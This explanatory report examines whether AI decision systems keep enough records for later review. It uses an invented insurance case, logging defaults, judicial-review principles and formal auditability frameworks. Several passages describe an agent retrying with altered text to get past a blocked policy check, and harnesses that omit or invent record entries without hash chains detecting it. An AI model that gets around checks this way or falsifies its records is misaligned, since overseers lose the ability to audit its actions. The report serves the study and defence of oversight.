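# Do Deployed AI Systems Keep Enough Context for Their Decisions to Be Reviewed Later?

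## What a later reviewer needs to know about an AI decision

Insurers, employers and government departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide individual cases, and any of those decisions may be reviewed months later. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025), an article on automated government in the United Kingdom, reports that the state has used at least fifty-five automated systems, many of which are not well understood. In many settings a person still makes the final decision, but James Alan Miller writes in the trade publication TechTarget that this person may be working from a summary, a score or a short list that software prepared. By the time someone complains, the organisation may have replaced the model and the employee may not remember a case that took a few seconds, so the reviewer has to rely on whatever the organisation kept.

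### The physiotherapy case

In this invented case, a patient asks a health insurer to pay for 20 sessions of physiotherapy. The insurer passes the request to a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. The insurer's developers have written a system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, which limits approvals to 12 sessions without a specialist's letter. A search tool fetches the relevant passage of the patient's insurance policy and adds it to the model's input. The model produces a draft that approves the request but includes doubts. A checking program rejects this draft because it lacks a required code, and the system calls the model again. The new draft refuses the request. A filter then deletes a sentence citing a medical guideline that supported approval. An employee sees the result on a screen and clicks "confirm". The number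 of completed cases on the managers' display goes up by one.

A guardrail is any rule or component that restricts what an AI system may take in, produce or do. The insurer has three. The 12-session line is a prompt guardrail, a restriction written as an instruction in the text given to the model. The checking program is a validator, which accepts or rejects an input, output or action based on its form or a rule, and a rejection often leads to a retry. The component that deleted the sentence is a heuristic filter, which uses a rule of thumb, such as a word list or a score cut-off, to block, remove or reroute content. The managers' display is a dashboard, which shows summary figures about many decisions.

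Developers add guardrails for practical reasons. According to *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, it is extremely difficult to make an underlying model perfectly safe, but a team can add a filter on top without retraining the model and update the filter separately. The article gives the example of a guardrail that blocks a clearly illegal or harmful answer or replaces it with a warning. In the physiotherapy case, guardrails helped shape the decision even though nobody had asked for anything harmful. The validator flagged only a missing code, but after the retry the decision had changed from an approval to a refusal.

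The decision context is everything that shaped one decision. In this case, that means the patient's request, the policy passage, the system prompt, the versions of the model and the policy, any threshold inside the filter, the approving draft, the deleted sentence, and what the employee saw and did. The decision record is the evidence the insurer keeps about the decision so that someone else can examine it later. A record exists only to the extent that somebody arranged for it beforehand.

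### What an ordinary log would keep

Most of that arranging happens in logging and tracing software. A log is a system's record of events in time order, and a trace links the log entries for every step of one request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for both, so its rules for generative AI give a fair idea of what an ordinary installation keeps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (a span is the entry for one step of a trace) requires the names of the operation and the model's provider. It recommends recording the name of the model that answered, the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, and the reason the model stopped writing. Recording is "opt-in" for the system instructions, the messages in both directions, the search query, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. The stated default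 is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs.

The conventions are still in development, and any developer can switch the optional fields on. The table applies the defaults to the invented case.

| Step | What existed at that moment | What a log at default settings would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The patient's words and any attachments | A conversation identifier, if the software has one, and a count of input tokens |
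| System prompt | The 12-session limit, in the wording in force that day | None of the wording |
| Policy search | The query, the passages found and their relevance scores | The fact that a search ran |
| Approving draft | An approval with the model's doubts written out | Model name, token counts, and "stop" as the reason for finishing |
| Validator | The rejected draft and the rule it broke | Nothing, unless the insurer's developers wrote an entry of their own |
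| Refusing draft | A refusal that still cited the guideline | Model name, token counts, and "stop" as the reason for finishing |
| Filter | The text before and after the deletion, and the rule that triggered it | At most, the fact that the filter ran |
| Confirmation | What the screen showed and what the employee made of it | A user account, a time and the status "approved" |
| Dashboard | A finished case with a changed outcome behind it | One more completed case |

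The rows for the two drafts are nearly the same. Both calls to the model succeeded technically, so neither row would show an error, and only the token counts might differ. A careful reader of the trace would notice an unexpected second call and might guess at a retry, but the trace would not show that the insurer's system had approved the request before refusing it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap. A policy check blocks an AI agent's email, the agent retries with altered text, and a person approves the new version, but the record includes only the final send. An auditor then cannot distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent got around the rule by retrying.

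There are good reasons for the sparse default. OpenTelemetry says that instructions, messages and outputs are often large and count as sensitive, and that storage costs, regulatory requirements and the need for separate access rules are grounds for leaving them out. NVIDIA's *Content Capture*, part of the documentation for its guardrail software, likewise tells developers to capture the full text of prompts and responses only when they need it, because the text can contain personal data, which is a serious concern for a health insurer. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. The project has yet to document a common way of writing those references, so for now each organisation has to work out its own.

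An insurer might have the system prompt in its developers' code archive, which is useful evidence that the 12-session line existed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates a system's declared configuration, which can show what an agent could do, from the record of a finished run, which is the only evidence of what it did. To establish whether the archived version of the prompt went to the model with this patient's request, the insurer needs a version number or a copy of the text saved from that run.

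A click on "confirm" is easy to log, but a reviewer can easily read too much into it. Zhao constructs a teaching example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email, and its agent sends a document to a press address after someone confirms in the chat window. The log shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under that user's account. That confirmation is not an authorisation, which in the example means a separate grant, approved by a person beforehand, that covers the recipient and the attachment. Zhao adds that even a complete set of records cannot show what the approver understood.

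The same limit applies to the insurance employee, and automation bias adds another reason for doubt. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) notes that many automated systems in government are in practice only partly automated, with a "human in the loop", and that one risk is automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. No record will settle whether this employee thought about the refusal or accepted it without thinking. But the insurer could keep a copy of the screen the employee saw. If it showed neither the approving draft nor the deleted sentence, a reviewer would know that even a conscientious employee had no chance to weigh them.

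Miller, in TechTarget, says enterprise software usually produces an audit trail, which records what happened, when, which user or system did it, and whether someone approved it. He contrasts this with a decision trail, which also preserves the evidence available, what the AI did with it, what the human reviewer saw and changed, which rule applied, and who owned the result. Miller is a journalist and offers no data for this distinction, but it fits the table closely, since nearly everything in the right-hand column belongs to the audit trail.

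### Four questions and the people who ask them

A reviewer of the physiotherapy decision needs to find out what happened, under which rule, whether it was proper, and who answers for it. Nian and colleagues use a shorter list for AI agents: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They call a system auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to answer these questions. They treat propriety as part of compliance with a stated policy. For decisions about people, it is better to assess the two separately, because an organisation can faithfully follow a bad rule.

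The events were, in order, an approval, a rejection on form, a refusal, a deletion and a click. The question about the rule is harder than it looks because there are two rules, the line in the system prompt and the text of the insurance policy. If the policy covers physiotherapy on a general practitioner's referral, then the system prompt is wrong and every decision made under it is suspect. A reviewer needs to compare both texts as they stood that day. A reviewer would also want to know why the draft was an outright refusal when the prompt allowed up to 12 sessions without a letter.

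Whether the decision was proper depends on what the insurer took into account, especially whether it considered the guideline. The draft refusal cited the guideline, so the information was in the system, but a filter removed it before the employee or the patient could read it. Several parties share responsibility. The employee confirmed the refusal, someone else wrote the 12-session line, a third person configured the filter, and an outside company probably supplied the model.

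Different people ask these questions, and they need different evidence. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes accountability as a relation between an actor, who must account for some conduct, and a forum, which receives and judges the account. Courts, regulators, auditors and affected individuals can all be forums.

The patient wants to know why the insurer said no and what would change the answer. If the missing letter was the obstacle, the patient can get one. If the guideline supports 20 sessions, it is the patient's best argument on appeal, but the filter removed it from the refusal. An internal auditor wants to know whether the insurer's controls do what managers believe they do. The auditor would look for other cases in which the outcome changed just after a rejection over a missing code, which is possible only if the validator's rejections are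 on file.

A regulator reviews decisions about many patients. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, observes that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has made a substantial number of decisions and patterns can be identified. The regulator therefore needs the same fields recorded for every patient, and one well-kept file is of limited use. A court usually considers a single dispute. A dispute with a private insurer would probably concern the contract, while one with a public health service could be a claim for judicial review, in which English courts examine whether a public body decided lawfully. Some of these reviewers can also rely on laws that require certain systems to keep logs.

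### Reviewing a decision and explaining a model

Much research on accountable AI has tried to explain models, for instance by showing which inputs most influenced an output. Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations can help with some concerns. But they argue that a model is only one part of how an organisation reaches a decision, so explaining the model often gives too little information for regulatory oversight or for assessing whether the organisation followed the law.

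The physiotherapy case shows this. Even a perfect tool for explaining the insurer's model would miss most of what matters to a reviewer. Applied to the refusing draft, the tool might correctly trace the refusal to the 12-session line and the absence of a letter. It would not cover the approving draft, which came from a separate call, or the validator, the filter and the employee, which are not part of the model. It also could not explain why somebody at the insurer chose the number 12, perhaps for medical reasons and perhaps to save money.

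Cobbe and colleagues therefore focus review on the decision-making process, which involves people as well as software, begins before any decision is made and continues afterwards. They call a process reviewable when the organisation keeps suitable records at each point, so that an outsider can examine both a single decision and the process as a whole. Their framework has four stages, divided into twelve steps. In commissioning, an organisation decides to automate something and settles what the system is for. Model building covers the data, training and testing. Decision-making covers the system's use on actual cases and the consequences, and investigation covers later checks of the system. At each stage the records should show "what actually occurs", which may differ from what a design document specified.

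The approach comes from English administrative law, the body of rules by which courts control public authorities. Cobbe's earlier paper, *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019), set out questions that judges and lawyers could ask about automated decisions in the public sector, when it was unclear how existing law would apply to them. Judges have long reviewed decisions whose inner workings they cannot inspect, since they have no access to an official's mind either. They mostly examine procedure. Sales explains that a court in judicial review typically asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the authority stayed within its legal powers and whether the result fell within the range of reasonable responses, rather than considering the merits of the decision.

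Several of the more specific rules show what is worth recording. A decision-maker must take into account all the relevant considerations and only those, so a reviewer needs the request, the retrieved passage and the guideline. A decision-maker must not fetter its discretion, which means that it may have a policy but must stay open to exceptions. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology, which Sales cites on this point, the House of Lords let a government department apply a fixed rule on grants so long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A flat limit of 12 sessions in a system prompt is open to challenge on that ground, and the doubts in the approving draft would be relevant evidence. A decision-maker also may not hand its discretion to someone else without authority, so a reviewer needs to know whether the employee who clicked "confirm" decided anything.

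The framework borrows its method of examination from judicial review, and that method works on any organisation that keeps the records. Applying it to a private insurer does not make the insurer subject to judicial review.

English law also imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, although statute or fairness may require them in particular cases. Cobbe and colleagues draw on this to argue that a decision can be open to review without a full explanation of how the decision-maker reasoned. However, Sales points out that opaque algorithms are in tension with the rule that authorities must use their powers for proper purposes. Records of procedure do not remove that tension. If the insurer's model had marked patients down for their postcode, a complete record of prompts, drafts and clicks might not reveal it. Finding such a fault requires an explanation of the model or a comparison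 across many cases, so this kind of inquiry and the review of procedure are better seen as complements.

Judicial review gives another reason to keep records as the process runs. Courts do not ordinarily order disclosure of documents in judicial review. They rely on the duty of candour, which requires the public authority itself to explain all the facts relevant to the issues. An authority that did not keep the approving draft cannot be candid about it. *The Inscrutable Code?* proposes making audits of algorithms part of the duty, so that courts are better informed about particular systems and the data behind them. Sales also reports that courts are markedly reluctant to accept justifications written after the event. That should concern anyone who plans to resubmit an old case to a language model and ask why it refused, because the answer would be new text written after the complaint. Sales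 is more hopeful about systems designed with review in mind, and counts a good audit trail among the potential benefits of automation.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* is a conceptual paper and does not test whether such records improve reviewers' findings. It also predates the spread of systems like the insurer's. Its model-building stage fits an organisation that trains a model for its own task, but here another company did most of that work, and the insurer shaped the outcome through its prompt, validator and filter. The paper's stages still apply, but much more of what a reviewer needs now arises at the time of the decision, in components that the organisation can change quickly.

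Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording too much, and ask for records that suit the context. An insurer that stored every word about every patient would build up a large, sensitive archive in which a reviewer might struggle to find anything. The approving draft and the deleted sentence are still easy choices to keep, because they are short, they bear directly on whether the insurer considered what it should have, and nobody can reliably recreate them later.

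## Formal accounts of what a record can settle

Even if the insurer follows that advice and keeps the approving draft and the deleted sentence, it cannot be sure that its file would satisfy a reviewer. Several papers from 2026 treat this as a general problem. They define what a reviewer has to conclude, then work out what evidence that conclusion requires. They cover AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results, but the definitions also fit the insurer's simpler system. Most of the results are proofs or arguments from definitions, so their value depends on how well the definitions match real reviews.

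### A verdict with five slots

Nian and colleagues begin with the end product of an audit. In their account, a defensible audit produces a verdict with five slots:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

The slot s holds the action under review, c the circumstances of that action, and ν (nu) the finding, "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy. The slot r holds the component, or chain of components, responsible for the action, and σ (sigma) the protection against unnoticed changes to the record. Each slot depends on a different property of the record, which gives five dimensions of auditability. The table lists the measures that determine whether an audit is possible.

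| Slot | Dimension | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | Action coverage rate (ACR) | Share of relevant actions that have any entry at all |
| s | Action recoverability | Record fidelity (RF) | Share of the needed fields that survive, averaged over the actions that have an entry |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Share of the phases of a run that the record reveals |
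| c | Lifecycle coverage | Gap burden (GB) | Total length of the phases that the record does not reveal |
| ν | Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Share of policies for which the record settles compliance |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness (AC) | Share of relevant actions with a fully recoverable chain of responsibility |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Integrity strength (IS) | A level from 0 to 3 |

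Three further measures describe how well an audit goes once it is possible: the delay before a violation becomes detectable, the average length of the recovered chains of responsibility, and the time needed to verify the record.

An invented example shows why the first dimension needs two measures. A system takes 10 actions that matter to its policies and logs 9 of them, so its coverage (ACR) is 9/10 = 0.9. Reconstructing an action takes five fields: the tool's name, its arguments, its result, the caller and the approval. Each entry holds three of them, so fidelity (RF) is 3/5 = 0.6. RF is an average over only the nine logged actions, so the missing tenth does not lower it. In total, the log holds 27 of the 50 fields a reviewer would want, or 54 per cent. If the developers cut every entry down to the tool's name, coverage stays at 0.9 but fidelity falls to 0.2. A manager who hears only that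 the system logs 90 per cent of its actions cannot tell which of these two logs the company has.

For lifecycle coverage, the physiotherapy case divides into six phases: the policy search, the first draft, the validator's check, the second draft, the filter and the employee's confirmation. At default settings, every phase except the validator's check leaves some trace, provided the filter logs that it ran. LPC is therefore 5/6 (about 0.83), and the gap burden is one step. Nian and colleagues added gap burden because the coverage rate is the same whether a missing phase has one step or a thousand. Both figures look good here even though the missing step turned an approval into a refusal, because neither measure accounts for a step's consequences.

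The paper acknowledges another weakness in lifecycle coverage. The measure counts only phases that occurred, but a reviewer who finds no entry for a phase cannot tell whether it did not occur or was not recorded. The paper suggests that systems may need to mark explicitly when each phase starts and ends, but leaves the problem open.

For policy checkability, suppose the insurer has four rules. An employee's account must confirm every decision. The system may call the model at most three times per request. The model must use the system prompt version that the medical director approved. The filter must not remove references to medical guidelines. The default log is enough to check the first two rules but not the last two, because it contains no prompt version and no text. The decidability rate is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

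An organisation then sets a threshold for each measure, and a run counts as auditable if it meets every threshold. Nian and colleagues give no empirical guidance on where to set them. If an insurer required lifecycle coverage of 0.8, the physiotherapy run would pass on that measure.

### One missing field

The paper's Proposition 1 concerns the policies that a record leaves open. Let π be a policy, F_π the set of fields needed to check it, and S_π the steps whose entries could supply those fields. Let F̂(s; L) be everything that the record L preserves about step s, pooled from all entries that touch that step. Then:

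If there is a field f in F_π such that f ∉ F̂(s; L) for every s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.

The symbol ⊥ means that compliance is undecidable from the surviving record. This is the result whenever a field that the policy needs is missing from every relevant entry, however many other events the system logged. The proof is that deciding the policy requires the pooled fields to include all of F_π, and they lack f. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It matters in practice because developers fix a log's format before any dispute arises, and that choice determines which disputes can be settled from the log.

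The insurer's rule about medical guidelines requires two fields, the text before the filter ran and the text after it. The filter's own entry could supply both, but the first could also come from the output of the second call to the model, and the second from the employee's screen. At default settings none of these entries contains any text, so the rule is undecidable, and adding more entries of the same kind would not change that. If the insurer starts recording model outputs and keeps a copy of each screen, the rule becomes decidable even though the filter still logs nothing about its work.

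The proposition is a little too strict, because it treats every required field as necessary in every case. Suppose an insurer must send a refusal within 30 days and cite a clause of the policy. The log shows that the letter went out on day 45, but its text is lost. The insurer broke the rule whatever the letter cited, so a reviewer does not need the missing field.

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, present an older method that handles such cases better. They represent an incomplete log as a structure in which each elementary statement is true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy containing only the statements that the log leaves unknown. They prove that the algorithm always finishes and that any later, fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy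 exactly when it satisfies the residual one. A reviewer therefore gets a list of what is still open instead of just the answer "undecidable".

### What a claim has to name

Organisations usually defend themselves with claims about many decisions at once, such as "an employee reviews every refusal". Zhao extends the framework from single actions to such claims. A claim is auditable when the required records can be obtained and it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the records contain, because it leaves these things unspecified. The idea comes from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks an organisation's statement against suitable criteria, after first asking whether the necessary evidence is available.

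An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted when the records establish that one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each of those actions conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao applies this to the firm whose agent emailed a press address after a confirmation in the chat window. The firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" does not specify a policy version, period, record or writer. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a person to approve a grant before the email goes out, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short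 fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The agent, the authorisation server that issues the grants, and the mail gateway that all external email must pass through each write a log that bears on the claim. The new claim covers less than the original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments.

Zhao considers this claim under five states of evidence. In the first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. A configuration contains no emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.

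In the second state, the three logs match for one email and show that it met the policy. The agent's log lists a grant, the server logged a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash that it had computed itself. Establishing the whole claim still requires the same match for every other delivery in March.

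The third state is the email to the press address. The gateway logged its delivery, the agent's log contains the confirmation from the chat window, and the server's log contains no grant for it. This one email contradicts the entire claim if the server's log is complete for the time when someone could have issued a grant. If the log had gaps, a missing entry would not show that no one issued a grant.

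In the example of the fourth state, the agent's log lists no grant for another email, and the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to report a violation, because the grant may have existed even though the records don't show it. The correct verdict is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate record-keeping failure.

In the last state, the firm hands over an agent log with valid signatures and an unbroken chain of hashes. The agent log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the agent log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email is undecidable too, until some other record shows who sent it.

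### Two histories with the same log

Zhao then proves that the problem in the last state is general. In one possible history of the month, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In another, it sends a, b and a third email, c, which has no grant, and its log omits c. The log lists only a and b in both histories, but the claim is true in the first and false in the second. An auditor who reads only this log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so "undecidable" is the only safe answer.

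The gateway's log resolves the ambiguity because it contains c. If a complete grant log contains no grant for c, the two logs together contradict the claim.

It follows that if an unlogged violation could always have happened without changing the independent records, no sound method can return "supported". Similarly, if only the audited party recorded that a person approved an action, the same records are consistent with a history in which nobody approved it. An organisation's own records can never show by themselves that it always followed a policy, although they may be enough to show that it broke one.

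The insurer's claim that an employee reviews every refusal has this problem. The confirmations come from the insurer's own software, and they would be the same in a history where the system sent some refusals directly to patients and logged nothing. To rule that history out, a reviewer needs a list of refusals from somebody else, such as the contractor that prints and posts the letters.

The proof assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents any. A recent experiment dropped the second assumption, which is generous to the audited party.

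### Sealed logs and missing entries

Integrity is the property that nobody has altered what was recorded, and completeness is the property that every relevant event was recorded. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels:

- Level 0 has no protection, so anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1 is an append-only log. Nobody can delete or reorder its entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
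- Level 2 is a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so that a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let a third party verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

All four levels concern only entries that exist. An action that was never logged changes no hash or signature, so the log still verifies. Zhao proves this as a consequence of the two-histories argument. It remains true even if an outside party holds a checkpoint (a saved fingerprint of the log), because the checkpoint covers only what the log contained. Without a checkpoint, the log's owner can also rewrite existing entries and recompute the chain.

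Timing also limits what a protected log can show. An organisation that signs an old log can show that nobody changed it after the signing, but the signature would not reveal an earlier change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that stores fingerprints of a log on a blockchain, can protect and check entries written before an attacker takes control of the agent's machine, but it cannot guarantee that later entries are true.

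Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the difference between integrity and completeness on coding agents. They studied the harness, the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and also writes the record of the run. They added a hash chain to one harness's record and then made the harness falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The team also kept a ledger outside the harness, with its own copy of the traffic between harness and model, and compared it with the record. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the record were inventions or changes. This comparison caught all 28 falsifications.

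The hash chain's failure here is expected under the definitions. The more troubling result came from a harness that nobody had tampered with. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, without saving the reply or the rejection. Rejections for multiple calls or badly formed arguments left gaps in the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one company's model, even though every entry in those records was true. The insurer's validator leaves the same kind of gap when it rejects a draft and calls the model again.

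Close reading does not reliably reveal that a reply is missing from a record. Dai and colleagues asked two language models to judge whether records were faithful. Of the 14 records with a missing reply, the first model called 7 unfaithful and the second called 8. But the first also rejected 5 of 13 honest records, and the second rejected 11 of 14, so they could not tell the two kinds apart. They spotted invented sentences more easily.

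Logging systems can be designed for completeness. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes completeness "by construction", in which the system must commit the log entry for an effect before that effect can occur. Telling an agent to log its own actions does not qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, has independent observers number the events on each channel, so that a lost entry leaves a visible gap in the numbers. It gives no such guarantee for channels without an observer.

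In both designs, a log is complete only for the events or channels that somebody chose to cover. In the physiotherapy case, if the insurer made it impossible to send a letter without a log entry, it would have a complete list of letters but no record of the approving draft, because a draft has no effect outside the system. A ledger of traffic with the model would contain both drafts, and the model provider may already hold part of that traffic. When Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 calls, each matched their ledger byte for byte. A reviewer who obtained such a copy could compare the second draft with the patient's letter and find the deleted sentence, even if the filter logged nothing, but would still not know which rule triggered the deletion.

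An outside record can also contain false information if the data is altered before reaching it. In a further test, Dai's team built a harness that changed a failed software test into a passed one before either the model or the record received the result. The ledger of model traffic stored the false result. A separate log of the programs that had run showed the real result in all 11 runs in which a test failed, because it held the test program's exit code. An independent writer therefore has to be close enough to an event to observe it directly. The experiments involved five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to insurance claims, though the general point about who writes the record should.

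### Replaying a decision and evaluating it

A complete and unaltered record may still contain the wrong kind of data. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) separates data that allow replay from data that allow evaluation. Replay means running the same system again on the same inputs to check whether the output is the same. Evaluation means judging whether the decision process was appropriate: whether the right data were available, the model suited the purpose, and the conditions for a human override were met. Solozobov argues that many logging systems keep enough data for replay but too little for evaluation.

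His example is a fraud check that gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. The payment goes through because the threshold for human review is 0.75, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. Replaying the check produces the same score and the same pass every time, but an investigator wants to know whether the score was right and whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for this type of payment. The record must therefore include the score, the threshold, the path through the rules and the reasons for the threshold. In the physiotherapy case, the 12-session limit corresponds to the 0.75 threshold, and the insurer could not learn whether that limit was defensible by rerunning the prompt.

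Replay is also less dependable for language models, because their output usually depends partly on chance. The same prompt might produce an approval on one run and a refusal on the next. A rerun that approved the 20 sessions would therefore not prove the original record false, nor would a second refusal show that the first was proper.

Evaluation often depends on the alternatives that a system rejected, and ordinary records of checks contain little about them. *Brain API* (2026) considers a checker that receives one proposal, admits or rejects it, and writes a log entry. It lists six questions that an auditor might try to answer from this log. The log shows whether the checker admitted the request and why it rejected a proposal. It does not show which component served the request, what else the system considered, whether an acceptable alternative existed, or whether anyone could rederive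 and check the decision. The paper promotes its own richer record, and it bases the comparison on the log's format, not on measurements of real audits.

The insurer's validator is a checker of this kind. If its developers had made it log every rejection, a reviewer would learn from the log that the first draft lacked a code, but not that the same approval would have been acceptable with the code filled in.

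*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a fuller format. Its six groups of fields cover the decision's context, its logic, its links to other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and the time and integrity of the record. Solozobov compares it with existing formats, including OpenTelemetry's, whose traces, in his reading, preserve the order of events and the causal links between services, but not the rationale for a decision, the alternatives or any assessment of quality.

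The same author rates how many of the six groups each kind of system fills by design, without extra instrumentation. Systems of fixed rules fill five, systems that combine a trained model with rules fill three, trained models with a human reviewer fill one, and systems of several cooperating agents fill none. These ratings are one researcher's reasoned judgments and have not been tested empirically, but they suggest a drawback of putting a rule in a prompt. If the insurer had written its limit as ordinary code, the code would state the threshold exactly and apply it the same way each time. When the limit is a line in a system prompt, the model processes it along with everything else, and nobody can read off how much it contributed to the refusal.

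A record with every field filled in may still not help a reviewer find an error. Solozobov describes a payment that should have scored 0.85 but scored 0.62 because the system was working from stale data. The record accurately preserves what the system received, and it looks the same as the record of a harmless payment. He calls such an archive "technically complete but epistemically empty". Similarly, if the insurer's search tool had fetched last year's policy wording, a complete and accurate record would contain that wording, and a reviewer would notice the mistake only by comparing it with a copy of the current policy from another source.

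Later events often expose a wrong decision about a payment, because the victim complains. In hiring and welfare decisions, as Solozobov points out, nobody observes what would have happened under the opposite decision. Likewise, no one will find out how the patient who was refused physiotherapy would have recovered with all 20 sessions. In such cases, a reviewer can judge only the quality of the process.

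### Where the formal accounts stop

The framework of Nian and colleagues covers structural policies, which are rules that a program can check against recorded fields, such as "This tool requires the user's prior approval." Rules like "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" can't be checked this way, and the paper leaves them as an open problem.

An estimate from health law gives some idea of how much this excludes. Garg and colleagues translated into logic all 84 clauses on sending personal health information in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They estimated that a program could settle every elementary condition in 17 clauses and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. In the remaining 43, people would have to judge more than a fifth of the conditions. One of their sample rules requires an organisation to answer a person's request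 for her own information as soon as feasible and within 30 days. A program can check the 30-day limit, but somebody has to judge what was feasible. They also leave it to a person to judge whether the reply contained the information requested, since it may be in ordinary prose. A language model could now attempt that judgment, but its decision would also need a record.

Suppose the patient's insurance covers treatment that is "medically necessary". A program could confirm the referral, count the sessions and look for a specialist's letter. The residual policy would still contain the question of whether this patient needed 20 sessions. Identifying that question precisely is useful because the reviewer can then take it to a doctor.

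The decidability rate does not show this remainder. It is a share of the policies on the organisation's own list, so an insurer can raise it by deleting the vague ones. Deleting "treat patients fairly", for example, would raise the rate without protecting patients any better. An empty list has a rate of 1 by convention. Readers therefore need to see the list to interpret a high rate.

A record also cannot establish what an approver understood, as Zhao accepts, and Solozobov adds that a trace cannot show whether a review was substantive or ceremonial. Both are right about proof, but a record can still contain relevant evidence. If the refusal had been on the employee's screen for two seconds before the click, most reviewers would conclude that the employee probably hadn't considered it carefully. The formal accounts do not allow for evidence that only makes something more likely, although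 courts and regulators regularly weigh such evidence.

The verdicts also don't show how many violations occurred. One unapproved email contradicts the claim about March as firmly as a thousand would. That is logically right for a claim about "every" email, but a regulator deciding what to do would want the number. Zhao sets aside sampling and materiality, which professional auditors use to handle large volumes and decide which errors matter.

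Legal responsibility is also a separate question. Nian and colleagues trace a chain of responsibility from the component that carried out an action back to whoever started the task. A log could let a reviewer recover that whole chain for the patient's refusal and still leave out the developer who wrote the 12-session line, because the developer delegated nothing in that run. Zhao states that a verdict on a stated policy does not by itself decide legal compliance or liability, and that the missing grant for the press email does not show that the user never meant to send it.

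Nobody has yet tried these methods on a complete audit. Nian's team tested separate mechanisms with its own tools, but did not use one deployed system's records to reach a defensible verdict on all five dimensions. Zhao's paper describes the experiment needed to test its method. Researchers would plant known violations in a full set of records, delete fields or whole logs, re-sign the trimmed versions, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, including a correct "undecidable". The number of false accusations would be especially interesting, because it is easy to mistake a missing approval record for proof that nobody approved.

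*Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on Zhao's result, proposes that certain decision records include an explicit statement of what they do not establish. This modest proposal, for which the paper credits earlier work, does not have to wait for the experiment. In the insurer's file, the entry for the click would then record that someone using the employee's account pressed "confirm" at a certain time, and that the entry is not evidence that this person read the refusal or knew about the approving draft.

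## Controlled tests of prompt rules, validators and filters

No one has yet run Zhao's proposed experiment, in which auditors work from records with known gaps. Researchers have tested individual guardrails many times, but usually to find out whether a model obeys a rule or a filter stops a harmful request. Few of these tests looked at records directly, but the results indicate what a guardrail removes before a log can record it, and which apparent signs of compliance a reviewer should distrust.

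### Prompt rules

Developers can make a validator's code write a log entry whenever it rejects a draft. A prompt rule, such as the insurer's 12-session line, enters the model with the rest of the input, so there is no separate step at which the rule takes effect and could be logged.

Changes to a prompt rule are just as easy to miss. If a developer changes a 12 in the rule to 10, the software runs as before, and unless the prompt version was saved, refusals from before and after the edit look the same in the records.

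Long sessions add another problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the harness usually has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the developer framework LangChain all rely on such summaries, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). In later steps, the model no longer receives anything the summary left out, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains.

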